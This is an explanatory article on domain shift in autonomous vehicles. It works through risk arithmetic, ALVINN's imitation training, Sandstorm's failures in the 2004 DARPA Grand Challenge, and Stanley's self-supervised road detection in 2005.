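# Domain shift in autonomous vehicles: failures outside the conditions they were built and tested for, from the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge onward

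## What domain shift is, and what "trained in favourable conditions" can mean

Domain shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system's makers trained, tuned and tested it and the conditions in which people use it. The term comes from machine learning, where programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. For an autonomous vehicle, a domain is the set of conditions its inputs come from, including the place, weather, light, type of road, traffic and state of the sensors. A car developed on dry suburban streets enters a new domain when it drives in sleet, or when mud covers half of its camera lens on those same dry streets. Entrants in the first DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles that the US Defense Department's research agency held in 2004, had to deal with domain shift, and robotaxi operators were still dealing with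 it in 2026.

Lists of what can change differ mostly in detail. *SHIFT*, a collection of simulated driving scenes by Sun, Segu and colleagues, lists weather, lighting, scenery, and the behaviour, appearance and number of other road users. It also separates discrete shifts (training in sun, testing in rain) from continuous ones (a sunny drive turning rainy). *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) describes a domain by five factors: rural or urban scene, season, weather (dry, rain or snow), day or night, and whether the other agents are cars or animals. Even this coarse scheme gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, and its "rain" category covers everything from drizzle to a cloudburst.

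A model in an autonomous vehicle takes an input, such as a camera image, and should produce the right answer, such as the positions of the pedestrians. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) distinguishes changes in how often each input occurs (covariate shift), how often each right answer occurs (label shift), and which answer is right for a given input (concept shift). "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives weather and lighting as typical causes of covariate shift. Moving a car from France to Britain also causes concept shift, because the right response to the same picture of an empty two-way road is now to drive on the other side. Some authors use "domain shift" and "covariate shift" as synonyms, but for vehicles the broader meaning of "domain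 shift" is more useful, since rules and road layouts change too.

Covariate shift describes thick fog poorly. Light mist changes how a pedestrian looks but leaves enough information in the image to detect her. Dense fog may leave no trace of her in the image, in which case no amount of training on foggy images will help, and the car needs another sensor or a lower speed.

### The same detector in two mixtures of weather

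Let P be the distribution of inputs and right answers in training and testing, and Q the distribution in deployment. The risk of a system f is its average loss, that is, the average cost of its errors:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[loss(f(x), y)].

A test on held-out data from P estimates R_P, but people on the street are exposed to R_Q. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes (P(x) ≠ Q(x)) while the distribution of labels given an input stays the same (P(y|x) = Q(y|x)), and the two risks can still differ greatly.

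Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, treat each distribution as a mixture of domains. If domain d has share p_d in the test data and q_d in use, and the system's risk inside that domain is R_d, both overall risks are weighted averages of the same numbers:

R_P = Σ p_d R_d and R_Q = Σ q_d R_d.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of objects in clear weather and 20% in rain. If 2% of the objects in its test set are seen in rain, it misses 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.38% overall. In a city where that share is 30%, it misses 0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 20% = 6.7%. The overall miss rate rises only because rain is more common; the model and its miss rate in each kind of weather are unchanged.

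The average also hides how the errors are distributed. No drive has a miss rate of 1.38%, because the car misses 1% of objects on a dry day and 20% while it is raining.

A condition absent from the test set has no effect on the score, however badly the model does in it. If the same detector misses 60% of objects in fog but the test set contains no fog, the score is still 1.38%. When fog replaces clear weather for 5% of the objects in the rainy city, the true miss rate rises from 6.7% to 9.65%, an increase no one could have predicted from the test result.

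Koh and colleagues distinguish the rain case from the fog case. They call it subpopulation shift when every domain in use also occurs in training but in different proportions, and domain generalization when the domains in use are new. They usually judge a model by its worst domain under subpopulation shift and by its average error on the unseen domains under domain generalization. They also allow for hybrids, such as a condition that is present in training but very rare. Most weather is probably a hybrid of this kind.

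A shift does not always do harm, though, so its effect has to be measured. Koh and colleagues left out some of the datasets they examined because the shift caused no appreciable drop in performance. One of these was on recognising objects in driving images from different locations.

### Where in the vehicle conditions matter

The detector is one of several connected parts in an automated vehicle. Sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light) collect raw data. Localisation estimates the vehicle's position from satellite signals, wheel rotation and a map. Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the road, obstacles and other road users. The planner uses that description to choose a path and a speed, and the control system moves the steering, throttle and brakes to follow them.

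Each link depends on different conditions. Low sun blinds a camera but not lidar, while spray and fog reflect laser light before it reaches an obstacle. Tall buildings block satellite signals, and roadworks make the map wrong. Perception software may have been trained without any examples of a pedestrian under an umbrella. A planner that relies on other drivers taking turns at a junction can wait for ever where they don't, and a braking distance that is right on dry asphalt is too short on ice. Mallak and Maalouf describe the classical chain as reliable but prone to compounding errors, so the link that visibly fails may only have received bad input from the one before. They contrast it with end-to-end control, in which one learned model converts images directly into steering.

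### The operational design domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker says it is meant to drive. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from SAE J3016, the engineering standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. The entry mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. Standardland's *ODD* gives two examples. One is a system for access-controlled freeways only, in low-speed traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings. The other is a vehicle that stays inside a mapped area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. ISO 34503 sets out a hierarchy of conditions for writing such descriptions. According to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, the standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4, because at level 5 the domain has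 no limits.

Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle with a declared domain should operate safely within the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state by handing over to a human driver or bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If the maker cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, it may have to narrow them.

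The operational design domain is what the maker declares, so it can differ from P, which depends on the data and tests. A company may declare "urban streets, day and night, light rain" after testing almost entirely in dry weather, and its cars will encounter domain shift without leaving the declared domain. ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind, which arise even though no component is broken. A car may also leave its declared domain and enter conditions that it happens to handle well.

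### Three things that "trained" can cover

People often explain a failure by saying that the vehicle was trained in easy conditions. "Trained" can cover three different things here.

In the strict sense, "trained" means that an algorithm learned parameters from data, such as the weights of a neural network. P is then represented by a training set, which engineers can inspect to count how often each condition appears. If it lacks snow, they can collect data in snow and retrain.

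It can also mean parameters that people tuned by hand on a test course, such as how tall a bump has to be to count as an obstacle, how hard to brake, and how far ahead to look. Here P is the conditions on the test course during the weeks of tuning, which often nobody recorded. A threshold that worked on a smooth track may cause the software to classify tufts of grass as obstacles elsewhere.

The software also contains design assumptions, which are things the engineers took to be always true, such as that the ground is roughly flat or that the map is current. No part of the system checks these assumptions against the data, so no amount of data will correct a wrong one, and somebody has to rewrite the code.

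Most of the 2004 vehicles, including Sandstorm, the Carnegie Mellon entry that got farthest, relied on hand-tuned parameters and design assumptions. Most of them therefore did not fail because of their training data, although the conditions they met did differ from those their builders had prepared for. A broken axle or a stuck brake belongs under none of the three headings.

### ALVINN: a network that learned by watching a driver

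Learned driving is nevertheless older than the Grand Challenges. From about 1989 to 1993, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) to steer the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. Mallak and Maalouf date end-to-end control from ALVINN. Its tiny network passed a sensor image of 30 by 32 pixels through four or five hidden units to 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network learned by back-propagation, which adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error in the output.

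In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version of the network on simulated road images and reported that it followed real roads "under certain field conditions". The simulation itself soon caused domain shift. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), he reports that the network did badly on a sharp bend when the artificial roads curved less than the test road. So he had the network learn from a human driver, with the current camera image as the input and the driver's steering as the correct output, and about five minutes of driving was enough.

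But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the training images never show the road from a metre too far to the left, together with the steering that would bring the van back. When the network drives by itself, it sooner or later drifts off centre, into a domain that its own small errors have produced and that nobody demonstrated. Good driving is therefore itself a favourable training condition. Long straight roads also harm training, because hundreds of near-identical images push the network towards always steering straight ahead.

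Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose. He gave up the idea because someone would have to switch learning off during each swerve away from the centre, and because it was dangerous in traffic. Instead his software shifted every image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 0.25 metres, as if the van had been standing elsewhere on the road, and corrected the steering direction to match. Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, his doctoral thesis, added rotations and gives the rule for the correction. The right arc is the one that leads back to a target point in the middle of the road, a distance l ahead. If driving straight on for that distance would leave the van d to the side of the target, the radius of the arc is

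r = (l² + d²) / 2d.

With the 45-metre lookahead he used on highways, a van parallel to a straight road but 0.6 metres off centre gets a very gentle correction, an arc with a radius of about 1,690 metres.

Even this repair could introduce a new domain shift. A shifted image has a blank strip at one edge, and Pomerleau's first method of filling it smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear was a good clue to the correct steering, so the network learned to use it, but images from real driving had no smear. A more realistic filling method cut the steering error on 100 test images by 37%.

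To measure the effect of the extra variety, Pomerleau trained three networks on 150 metres of bicycle path that ended in a long right turn, then ran them at 4 mph on another 100 metres. The first network, trained only on the camera's original images, soon drove off the right side. The second, which also trained on shifted and rotated images, completed the stretch, on average 28.9 cm right of centre. The third added a buffer of earlier images to preserve variety, and it averaged 2.7 cm. All three received the same number of training images, so the difference came from the distribution of the images rather than their quantity. However, the test was short, and Pomerleau attributes the first network's exit to the right turn at the end of training, so the result is stronger evidence about monotonous training than about missing examples of recovery.

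Rarer objects caused a different problem. One highway network had trained on a stretch with grass all along the left side, where the size of the grass patch in the corner of the image was an excellent guide to steering. Where a guardrail replaced the grass, the steering error more than doubled, and Pomerleau writes that the van would have left the road and crashed. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* proposes this general mechanism for failures under covariate shift, in which the stable link between input and answer may hold only for some features of the input and a model can come to rely on others. Here the lane markings were still a reliable guide, but the network had come to rely on the grass. Painting random guardrail-like shapes into the training images reduced the error on guardrail scenes to about the same level as on other scenes.

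ALVINN networks trained in sun, cloud or rain could drive in the other two conditions but not in snow, and those trained in snow could drive only in snow. The system's image processing favoured blue because asphalt is bluer than grass or dirt, so the road normally appeared brighter than its surroundings. Snow reversed this contrast, causing both the hand-designed image processing and the learned weights to fail. Other parts of the system were also designed by hand. Pomerleau set the lookahead by trial and error to the distance the van covers in two to three seconds, and the image shifting was based on the assumption that the ground was flat.

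A single network could learn both kinds of road if the training images covered both, as Pomerleau showed for snow. But training took longer, and he found that separate "expert" networks for different conditions performed better. The two road types also had little in common for a network this small. On lined highways its hidden units learned to detect painted lines, while on single-lane roads they responded to road edges and road-shaped patches. One way to choose the right expert was to mark on a map where the road type changed. Another was to check the shape of each network's output, which should be one smooth hill around the chosen direction, and to trust the network less the further its output was from that shape.

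ALVINN's longest highway run covered 21.2 miles in open traffic at an average of 45 mph. It ended when the road's width changed and the safety driver had to take the wheel.

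## The 2004 Grand Challenge: from a speedway course to the Mojave Desert

When ALVINN reached a road it could not follow, its safety driver took the wheel. The vehicles in the first DARPA Grand Challenge, on 13 March 2004, had nobody on board, and race staff could only track them by radio and stop them. DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in the shortest time under ten hours. No team won the prize. Sandstorm, built by Carnegie Mellon's Red Team, went farthest, covering 7.4 miles.

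### A short course and a long one

In the week before the race, DARPA ran a qualifying event on a course about 1.4 miles long at the California Speedway, a motor-racing track east of Los Angeles. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the course's fixed and moving obstacles represented those that vehicles might meet on the real route, so the agency intended the speedway as a sample of the desert. Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* mentions cones, sand traps, fences and a parked car.

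Most teams did not finish even this course. *Challenge 1 Robo Racers 0* (2004) reported that none of the vehicles that tried on the first day completed it. Sandstorm was the only one to finish in the first round, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Sandstorm Qualifies for $1 Million DARPA Grand Challenge*. By the end of the week, eight of the 21 teams had finished the course, nine had covered part of it, two had got no farther than the starting area, and two had withdrawn. DARPA picked 15 teams for the race, so at least seven of them had not completed the easier course.

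The teams received the desert route about three hours before the start. It had 2,586 waypoints, according to the Red Team's technical report, *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2004). Each waypoint had a speed limit and a width, and together these defined the route corridor, the strip of ground the vehicles had to stay inside.

Route Fifty's *Grand Challenge Wrapup* (2004) lists rocks, steep slopes, dry lake beds, water, mud, cattle guards and sand along the route, but the vehicles reached only the beginning. Popular Science describes the first stretch as a flat, looping dirt road with four gates, each about 12 feet wide. After mile 4, a narrow, rocky road climbed Daggett Ridge in tight switchbacks, with the hillside on one side and a drop on the other. Beyond the mountains the route was flatter, straighter and easier, according to Scientific American's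 eyewitness account, *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge*. Some teams complained that DARPA should have run the race in the other direction, although the Primm end had silt beds and a steep ridge of its own. How far the leaders got therefore depended partly on where the ridge was on the route.

Nagle (2004), who had been developing his own vehicle, noted in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* that race day was not especially hot, cold or windy and that no vehicle ran for long. He concluded that the race had produced no new information about what works in desert driving.

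Eight vehicles finished the speedway course and none finished the desert route, but distance as well as terrain may explain the difference, because the desert route was a hundred times as long. The four vehicles that got farthest in the desert covered 25.3 miles between them and each stopped for good once, an average of one stop every 6.3 miles. If a stop is equally likely on every mile, the chance of completing a course of L miles is e^(−L/6.3). A vehicle that was just as unreliable on the speedway as in the desert would therefore have had about an 80% chance of finishing the 1.4-mile speedway course and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finishing the 142-mile desert route.

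The contrast between the speedway and desert results nearly disappears over equal distances. Thirteen vehicles attempted the desert route, and four (31%) got past 1.4 miles. On the speedway, eight of 21 teams (38%) completed that distance. The comparison is rough, because DARPA had removed the weakest vehicles before the race, while teams had more than one try at the speedway. Still, the totals alone are weak evidence that the move to the desert caused the vehicles to fail, and any stronger evidence has to come from the individual failures.

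### How the fifteen entries ended

DARPA's official results give one or two sentences for each selected vehicle.

| Team | Miles | What happened, according to DARPA |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team (Sandstorm) | 7.4 | Left the course on mountain switchbacks and caught on a berm (a bank of earth beside the trail) |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Drove into an embankment and stuck |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | Paused to let a tow truck pass, then stuck on a football-sized rock |
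| Golem Group | 5.2 | Stopped on a steep hill with too little throttle |
| Team Caltech | 1.3 | Went through a fence and could not get back through it |
| Team TerraMax | 1.2 | Sensed bushes and backed up several times, then could not proceed |
| SciAutonics I | 0.75 | Left the route and did not find it again in 90 minutes |
| Team CIMAR | 0.45 | Tangled in wire |
| Team ENSCO | 0.2 | Flipped over at its first 90-degree turn |
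| Virginia Tech | Start area | Brakes locked |
| Axion Racing | Start area | Circled the wrong way |
| Team CajunBot | Start area | Brushed a wall on the way out of the chute |
| Palos Verdes High School | Start area | Hit a wall |
| Team TerraHawk | None | Withdrew before the start |
| The Blue Team | None | Withdrew before the start |

Most of these entries record where and how a run ended, but not why. The reasons Sandstorm's run ended are known in detail because the Red Team published an analysis of its logs less than three months later.

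### How Sandstorm chose its path

Much of the planning for Sandstorm, a military Humvee, took place before it set off. A program computed a path through the corridor using maps, elevation data and GPS tracks that the team had recorded by driving desert trails. Fourteen people, each working on a different stretch, then corrected the path against aerial images.

On the road, the main sensor was a long-range lidar that swept a single line across the ground ahead. It sat on a gimbal, a motorised mount that held it steady and turned it towards the coming stretch of path. For each point on the line, the software fitted a straight line to the neighbouring points within half a vehicle's width. It scored the ground by how steep the fitted line was and how far the points scattered around it, and the worst score counted. Then it looked for connected safe ground inside the corridor and moved the planned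 path sideways towards the middle of it. The rule was

u_{k+1} = u_k + K_p e + K_d ė,

where u is the sideways shift, e is the remaining error, ė is how fast the error is changing, and the constants K_p and K_d determine how strongly the path reacts. If the laser data looked invalid, the software ignored them and followed the planned path by GPS alone.

The team wrote this software after learning that most of the route would follow trails and poor dirt roads. Its main design assumption, that such roads have berms or rough ground along their edges, was therefore about the desert, not the speedway.

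### Six incidents in 25 minutes

Eight minutes and 43 seconds into the run, Sandstorm approached a gate from slightly to the left of the opening. The gate was about 3.6 metres wide and the vehicle about 2.25 metres, which left about 70 centimetres on each side if it was centred. The lidar detected the posts and the software correctly marked them as obstacles, but Sandstorm's path hardly changed and it hit one. Nineteen seconds later it hit another post at a second gate on the same road crossing.

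Urmson and colleagues trace both collisions to the assumption about road edges. A berm appears in scan after scan, so the path has time to shift and stays shifted, whereas a post appears only briefly. The software also placed each obstacle where the laser line crossed the path, so the sideways shift that should have taken Sandstorm around the post began behind it. The rule for shifting the path was overdamped and reacted too slowly to help. Perception worked in both cases, but path planning failed, which the team describes as a known weakness.

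The third incident was harmless in itself. Sandstorm stopped for about five seconds, probably because of a false signal in the government-issued emergency-stop system, which had caused similar stops in testing. The system's supplier suspected electromagnetic interference. About 40 metres after restarting, Sandstorm hit a third fence post for the same reason as the first two. The post was reinforced and Sandstorm was moving slowly, so the vehicle pushed against it for almost two minutes before it gave way.

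After another 13 minutes of winding trail, Sandstorm hit a large boulder. The planned route here lay about a metre left of the road's centre, for reasons the team could not explain. The onboard software had found the road and was following it along the right-hand edge of the strip within which it could adjust the path. When that strip narrowed to one metre, it forced the vehicle off the good ground. The lidar had also detected the boulder, and Urmson and colleagues judge that the software would have steered around it if the limits had been looser. The impact threw Sandstorm off the trail, but its recovery software reversed the vehicle and brought it back.

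The technical report gives two versions of where the limit came from. Its account of the incident attributes the limit to the team's own corridor, which lay inside DARPA's wider one, while its list of lessons attributes it to the boundaries in DARPA's route file. In both versions, the design relied on the planned route and the vehicle's estimate of its position being accurate enough for a hard limit.

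The run ended at 25:11 in a hairpin on Daggett Ridge. Two filters checked each laser scan before the software used it. The first discarded a scan if the middle of the safe ground had moved by a distance outside a set range since the previous scan. The second discarded a scan if the new position lay outside a cone extending from the old one. The team had added both filters during early testing, when the gimbal's control software was unreliable and the lidar could point in an odd direction.

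The planned path consisted of straight segments, so it turned through a sharp angle at the hairpin where a smooth curve would have turned gradually. The sharp angle triggered the filtering, and the software discarded scans in which its own classification of the terrain was still reasonable. Sandstorm then followed GPS blindly. Three errors pushed it towards the inside of the bend, and the team estimates that they contributed about equally:

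- The GPS position was off in that direction.
- The straight segments of the planned path cut across the curve.
- The steering method, called pure pursuit, aims at a point on the path some distance ahead, much as Pomerleau's correction rule did, and so tends to cut corners.

Together they put Sandstorm 1.5 to 2 metres left of the road's centre. Its left wheels slipped over the edge, and the vehicle came to rest against a rock buried in the soil. The wheels spun for 400 seconds and melted the rubber off the front tyres before the crew following Sandstorm switched it off.

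GPS error played some part in each of these failures. Urmson and colleagues think that Sandstorm would probably have avoided them all with a perfect position estimate, but they do not call GPS the root cause, because the onboard software should have corrected errors of that size. They also note that all the incidents happened close to power lines, whose effect on the positioning unit they had not determined.

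### The qualifying module, the spare lidar and the low sun

Three other differences between the tests and the race look like obvious culprits, but none of them caused any of the six incidents.

Sandstorm's team wrote one software module only for the speedway, because the qualifying course there included a moving obstacle. The module used two short-range lidars on the front bumper. From each pair of scans, it built a grid of the ground ahead and marked a cell as occupied if enough laser returns fell in it. If an occupied cell lay close ahead and within half a vehicle's width of the path, the module set the speed to zero. Sandstorm started again when the obstacle moved away.

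The module worked reliably on the speedway, but it also classified gently sloping hills as obstacles. These false positives would have stopped the vehicle repeatedly in the desert, so the team removed the module for the race. Sandstorm therefore raced with different software than it had used to pass DARPA's test, a clear case of building to a known test. Removing the module probably did no harm, because it could stop Sandstorm but not steer it around obstacles. If it had detected the first fence post, the vehicle would have stayed in front of the post until someone ended the run.

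The lidar had also changed. During testing in Nevada, Sandstorm rolled over at roughly 50 mph when an overlap in its planned route made it turn very sharply. Popular Science dates the crash to ten days before the race and reports the team's view that the vehicle never again avoided obstacles as reliably. The later technical analysis supports only the narrower claim that the replacement lidar was slower, producing 15 scans a second instead of the original's 20, the rate for which the team had designed its filtering. At Sandstorm's top speed of 36 mph, the vehicle moved 1.1 metres between scans instead of 0.8. As a result, the software discarded laser data several times when Sandstorm accelerated to high speed. This was a domain shift in the state of the sensors, but the data loss happened on easy ground, and Urmson and colleagues found no role for it in any incident. The replacement lidar's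 data clearly showed the posts and the boulder.

The conditions affected Sandstorm's cameras most. The vehicle left at 6:30 in the morning and drove east, into the rising sun, for much of the early route. Glare, poor exposure and reflections inside the protective dome made much of the stereo imagery useless for measuring distance. This did not affect the vehicle's path, because the navigation software that Urmson and colleagues describe steered by laser data. The morning sun did not make cameras unusable for every vehicle. According to Scientific American, Digital Auto Drive's pickup sensed the terrain ahead with only a pair of colour video cameras, and it came third.

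### Sorting the failures

Six of the 15 entries provide almost no evidence about desert driving, because two teams withdrew and four vehicles failed in the start area. Virginia Tech's brakes locked, which was a mechanical fault. According to Popular Science, the Palos Verdes car, built by a high school team, lurched right towards the grandstand, then turned hard left into a concrete barrier after quick software changes. DARPA gives no cause for Axion Racing's wrong turn or CajunBot's brush with the wall, but neither vehicle had reached the desert trail.

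Four others failed within 1.3 miles. Caltech's vehicle hit a fence at a gate, CIMAR's ran into wire, SciAutonics I lost the route, and ENSCO's vehicle overturned at a right-angle bend. These look like failures of weak designs that a harder test could have exposed almost anywhere. The evidence is thin, however, and a mechanical fault could also have overturned the ENSCO vehicle.

The Golem Group's vehicle is the clearest example of a failure caused by changed conditions. Mason, Radford and colleagues (2007), in *The Golem Group / UCLA Autonomous Ground Vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge*, explain that their first vehicle stopped on the slope because a safety limit on the throttle was too conservative. The limit was suitable for gentler terrain but too low for a steep hill.

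TerraMax, a 32,000-pound truck, is probably another example, since its software treated bushes beside the road as a danger. Nagle records that it had hit a stationary vehicle during qualifying, so its obstacle detection had both missed a real obstacle and reacted to harmless ones. DARPA's wording leaves unclear whether the bushes finally stopped it.

Bruce Hall, who helped build Digital Auto Drive's pickup, told Scientific American that it came to a fork, headed for the middle and got a rock under a front wheel, and that the software did not accelerate hard enough to climb over it. Nagle suspected instead that the vision system measured depth from the vehicle's own motion and so had no data after the pause. Hall's account is more credible, because he knew the system and because two cameras side by side can measure depth while standing still. If he is right, the software lacked a behaviour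 it needed on rough ground.

SciAutonics II got stuck at about the same time as Sandstorm and not far behind it. The two teams suspected a common problem with their use of GPS on that part of the course.

Sandstorm's failures came partly from changed conditions and partly from weak design. The mountain road had hairpins with a drop on one side, but the filters that threw away good data there were a software fault that a single tight bend on a test track might have revealed. The failure involving fence posts was more clearly due to design, because the posts stood on flat ground and the qualifying course also had fences.

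### Whether easy training was the cause

A popular explanation for the result is that the vehicles had trained in easy conditions and then met hard ones. Training data cannot be to blame in Sandstorm's case, since Urmson and colleagues describe no component that learned from any. (Stanley, the car that won the second race in 2005, did learn part of its picture of the road from examples.)

The explanation fits little better if "training" means tuning and practice, because the Red Team also prepared outside the speedway. Sandstorm was making autonomous test runs in the Mojave in February, when most of its competitors had yet to connect all their electronics, and the team had surveyed many possible routes on the ground. Its preparation was closer to race conditions than most other teams' was, which is probably one reason it got farthest.

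The filters are the clearest evidence against the popular explanation. They were a sensible precaution while the gimbal was unreliable, but they did harm once the lidar was pointing correctly. In this case, the software had been fitted to worse sensor conditions than those of the race.

Good results on the speedway did somewhat predict performance in the desert. According to Scientific American, Sandstorm, SciAutonics II and Caltech's vehicle had run the qualifying course fastest and with the fewest mistakes. Sandstorm and SciAutonics II then went farthest in the desert, although Caltech's vehicle was out after 1.3 miles.

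Excessive speed is another possible explanation. The Red Team's software initially predicted that the route would take 13 hours, so the team raised the planned speeds and cut safety margins to bring the time under ten. Red Whittaker, the team's leader, later defended that decision. The technical analysis does not attribute any of the six incidents to speed, and Sandstorm was moving slowly when it hit the third fence post, so speed cannot be the main explanation for the fence post collisions. It may still have reduced the room for error elsewhere.

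In their own list of lessons, Urmson and colleagues put more weight on the lack of time. They write that the compressed schedule forced them to drop important features and kept them from fully verifying the onboard software. They had bought a powerful computer to simulate the vehicle's motion while planning, but never finished the planner that needed it. They had also mounted a radar to see through dust, but could not extract clean enough data to use it for navigation. Their main technical remedy was to replace the single line of laser data with a map built from many scans, which would have recorded obstacles in their true positions and made the filters unnecessary.

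More time would have helped with each failure in a different way. The team already knew about the weakness behind the fence-post collisions but needed time to rewrite the planner. The filter problem might have shown up if Sandstorm had driven a sharply angled path around a tight bend. Test drives on other trails would not have revealed that the planned route was a metre off beside one boulder, so the software had to allow for errors in the route and in its estimate of the vehicle's position.

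## The 2005 Grand Challenge: a car that relearned the look of the road as it drove

DARPA ran the race again on 8 October 2005, 19 months after the first attempt, and doubled the prize to $2 million. This time five vehicles finished. The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that a Stanford University team had programmed to learn the colour of the road while driving on it.

In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) counts 195 applicants, 43 teams at the qualifying event and 23 at the start. Four vehicles finished within the ten-hour limit: Stanley, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm and H1ghlander, and Gray Team, an entry from Louisiana. A fifth vehicle, the truck TerraMax, was about 80 miles in when officials halted it for the night at sunset, and it completed the route the next day. All but one of the 23 got farther than the best vehicle had in 2004.

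### An easier course, and a familiar one

The route was also easier, according to Cremean (2006), in *System Architectures and Environment Modeling for High-Speed Autonomous Navigation*, a doctoral thesis by a member of Caltech's team. It compares the two route files:

| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Length (miles) | 142 | 132 |
| Waypoints | 2,586 | 2,935 |
| Corridor, centre to edge (feet): lowest / median / highest | 6 / 8 / 800 | 5 / 6 / 50 |
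| Speed limit (mph): lowest / median / highest | 2 / 20 / 60 | 5 / 20 / 45 |

The 2005 route file gave a waypoint every 72 metres on average, compared with every 88 metres in 2004, and its corridor was never very wide, so the vehicles had more precise information about where the road was. The desert roads had also been graded before the race, and there were no man-made obstacles inside the corridor. Still, the route had more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees and ended with Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side.

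The easier route cannot explain all of the improvement. In testing before the race, Caltech's new vehicle drove itself across all of Daggett Ridge, where Sandstorm's 2004 run had ended.

Stanley's builders prepared the car on the Stanford campus, on the 2004 race route and in the Sonoran Desert in Arizona (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006). The 2005 race started and finished in Primm, where the 2004 route had ended, so the team had developed the car in conditions close to those of the race.

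The team measured progress by the average distance between failures serious enough for the safety driver to intervene. That distance rose from about one mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005. At the July rate, if failures were equally likely on every mile, the chance of completing the 132-mile race was e^(−132/20), or about one in 700. The car then drove 418 miles without any failure, including a single run of 200 miles. This was still limited evidence, because a car that failed every 140 miles on average would have had a 5% chance of the same record and only a 39% chance of finishing the race. Both estimates of the chance of finishing also assume that the race would be no harder than the test trails.

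### Why a fixed picture of the road would not do

Stanley carried five lidars on its roof, pointing forward and tilted down at slightly different angles. They detected obstacles up to about 22 metres away, which the team considered enough for driving at up to 25 mph, a speed at which the car covers that distance in two seconds. But the team estimated from the 2004 route that Stanley would have to reach 35 mph to complete the challenge, and at that speed it would cover the same distance in 1.4 seconds.

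A colour camera could extend the view to about 70 metres. But a camera image does not directly measure height, so software has to judge from appearance whether a surface is drivable. Thrun and colleagues thought a fixed rule would fail because the road's appearance depends on its surface material, the light and the dust on the lens, all of which change during a drive.

Some of these changes are covariate shift, as when dust alters the image of a road that is still a road. A rule based on colour also faces concept shift, because the same grey-brown can be gravel road on one stretch and a bank of rubble on the next. A larger set of desert photographs would not fix this, because a pixel's colour alone does not show whether it is road.

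The lidars could already identify drivable ground close to the car, so the software used that ground as a constantly updated set of examples and looked for similar colours farther away. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) presents this as an alternative to learning a model of the road in advance. "Self-supervised" means that the system produces its own training labels, here from the lidars, instead of relying on people to mark the road in each picture.

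### From a patch of ground to a speed limit

For each camera image, the software went through these steps:

1. It found a four-sided patch in the lidar map, typically 10 to 20 metres ahead, in which every cell was drivable.
2. It projected the patch into the camera image and took the pixels inside it as examples of road.
3. It grouped those pixels into a few clusters by their red, green and blue values. Each cluster was a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean colour μ, a covariance Σ (how much the colours vary around the mean) and a mass m (the number of pixels behind it).
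4. It compared each new Gaussian with those in memory. If the nearest was close enough, the software merged the two. Otherwise it stored the new one, and if the memory was full it discarded the Gaussian with the least mass.
5. It multiplied every stored mass by a factor slightly below one, so that old examples gradually counted for less.
6. It removed the sky from the image, marked each remaining pixel as drivable if its colour was near a stored Gaussian, and kept only the regions connected to the original patch.

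The comparison in step 4 used the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the gap between two means relative to the spread of the colours:

d² = (μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ (Σ_i + Σ_j)⁻¹ (μ_i − μ_j).

When the software merged two Gaussians, it averaged their means and covariances, weighted by each Gaussian's mass.

The arithmetic is simpler with brightness alone instead of three colours. Suppose the memory holds a Gaussian with mean 120, variance 100 and mass 3,000, and the threshold for merging is 1. A new patch has mean 128, variance 100 and mass 1,000. The squared distance is 8² / (100 + 100) = 0.32, so the two merge, and the new mean is (3,000 × 120 + 1,000 × 128) / 4,000 = 122. If the patch had a mean of 150 instead, the squared distance would be 30² / 200 = 4.5. The software would leave the old Gaussian at 120 and start a new one at 150.

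Merging lets the model adapt to slow changes, such as the sun rising, while adding new Gaussians lets it adapt to sudden ones, such as the end of the asphalt. At the qualifying event, Stanley drove from pavement onto grass, and the software classified the grass as drivable in less than a second while still marking hay bales as obstacles.

Without the fading in step 5, merging would soon have almost no effect. The camera delivered about 12 images a second. If each added 1,000 pixels to the same Gaussian, its mass after a minute would be 720,000, and one more image would move the mean only about 1/720 of the way towards the new image's average colour. With an illustrative fading factor of 0.9, the mass settles at 9,000 and each new image has a weight of 10%. But fading also discards colours the software may need again.

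Stanley's team used the resulting map to limit the car's speed, not to steer it. If the map showed no drivable corridor out to 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, the speed at which the lidars alone were sufficient. The grass at the qualifying event illustrates why the team did not let the map steer. The software classified the grass as undrivable until the car was on it, so a planner that steered by colour would have avoided drivable ground.

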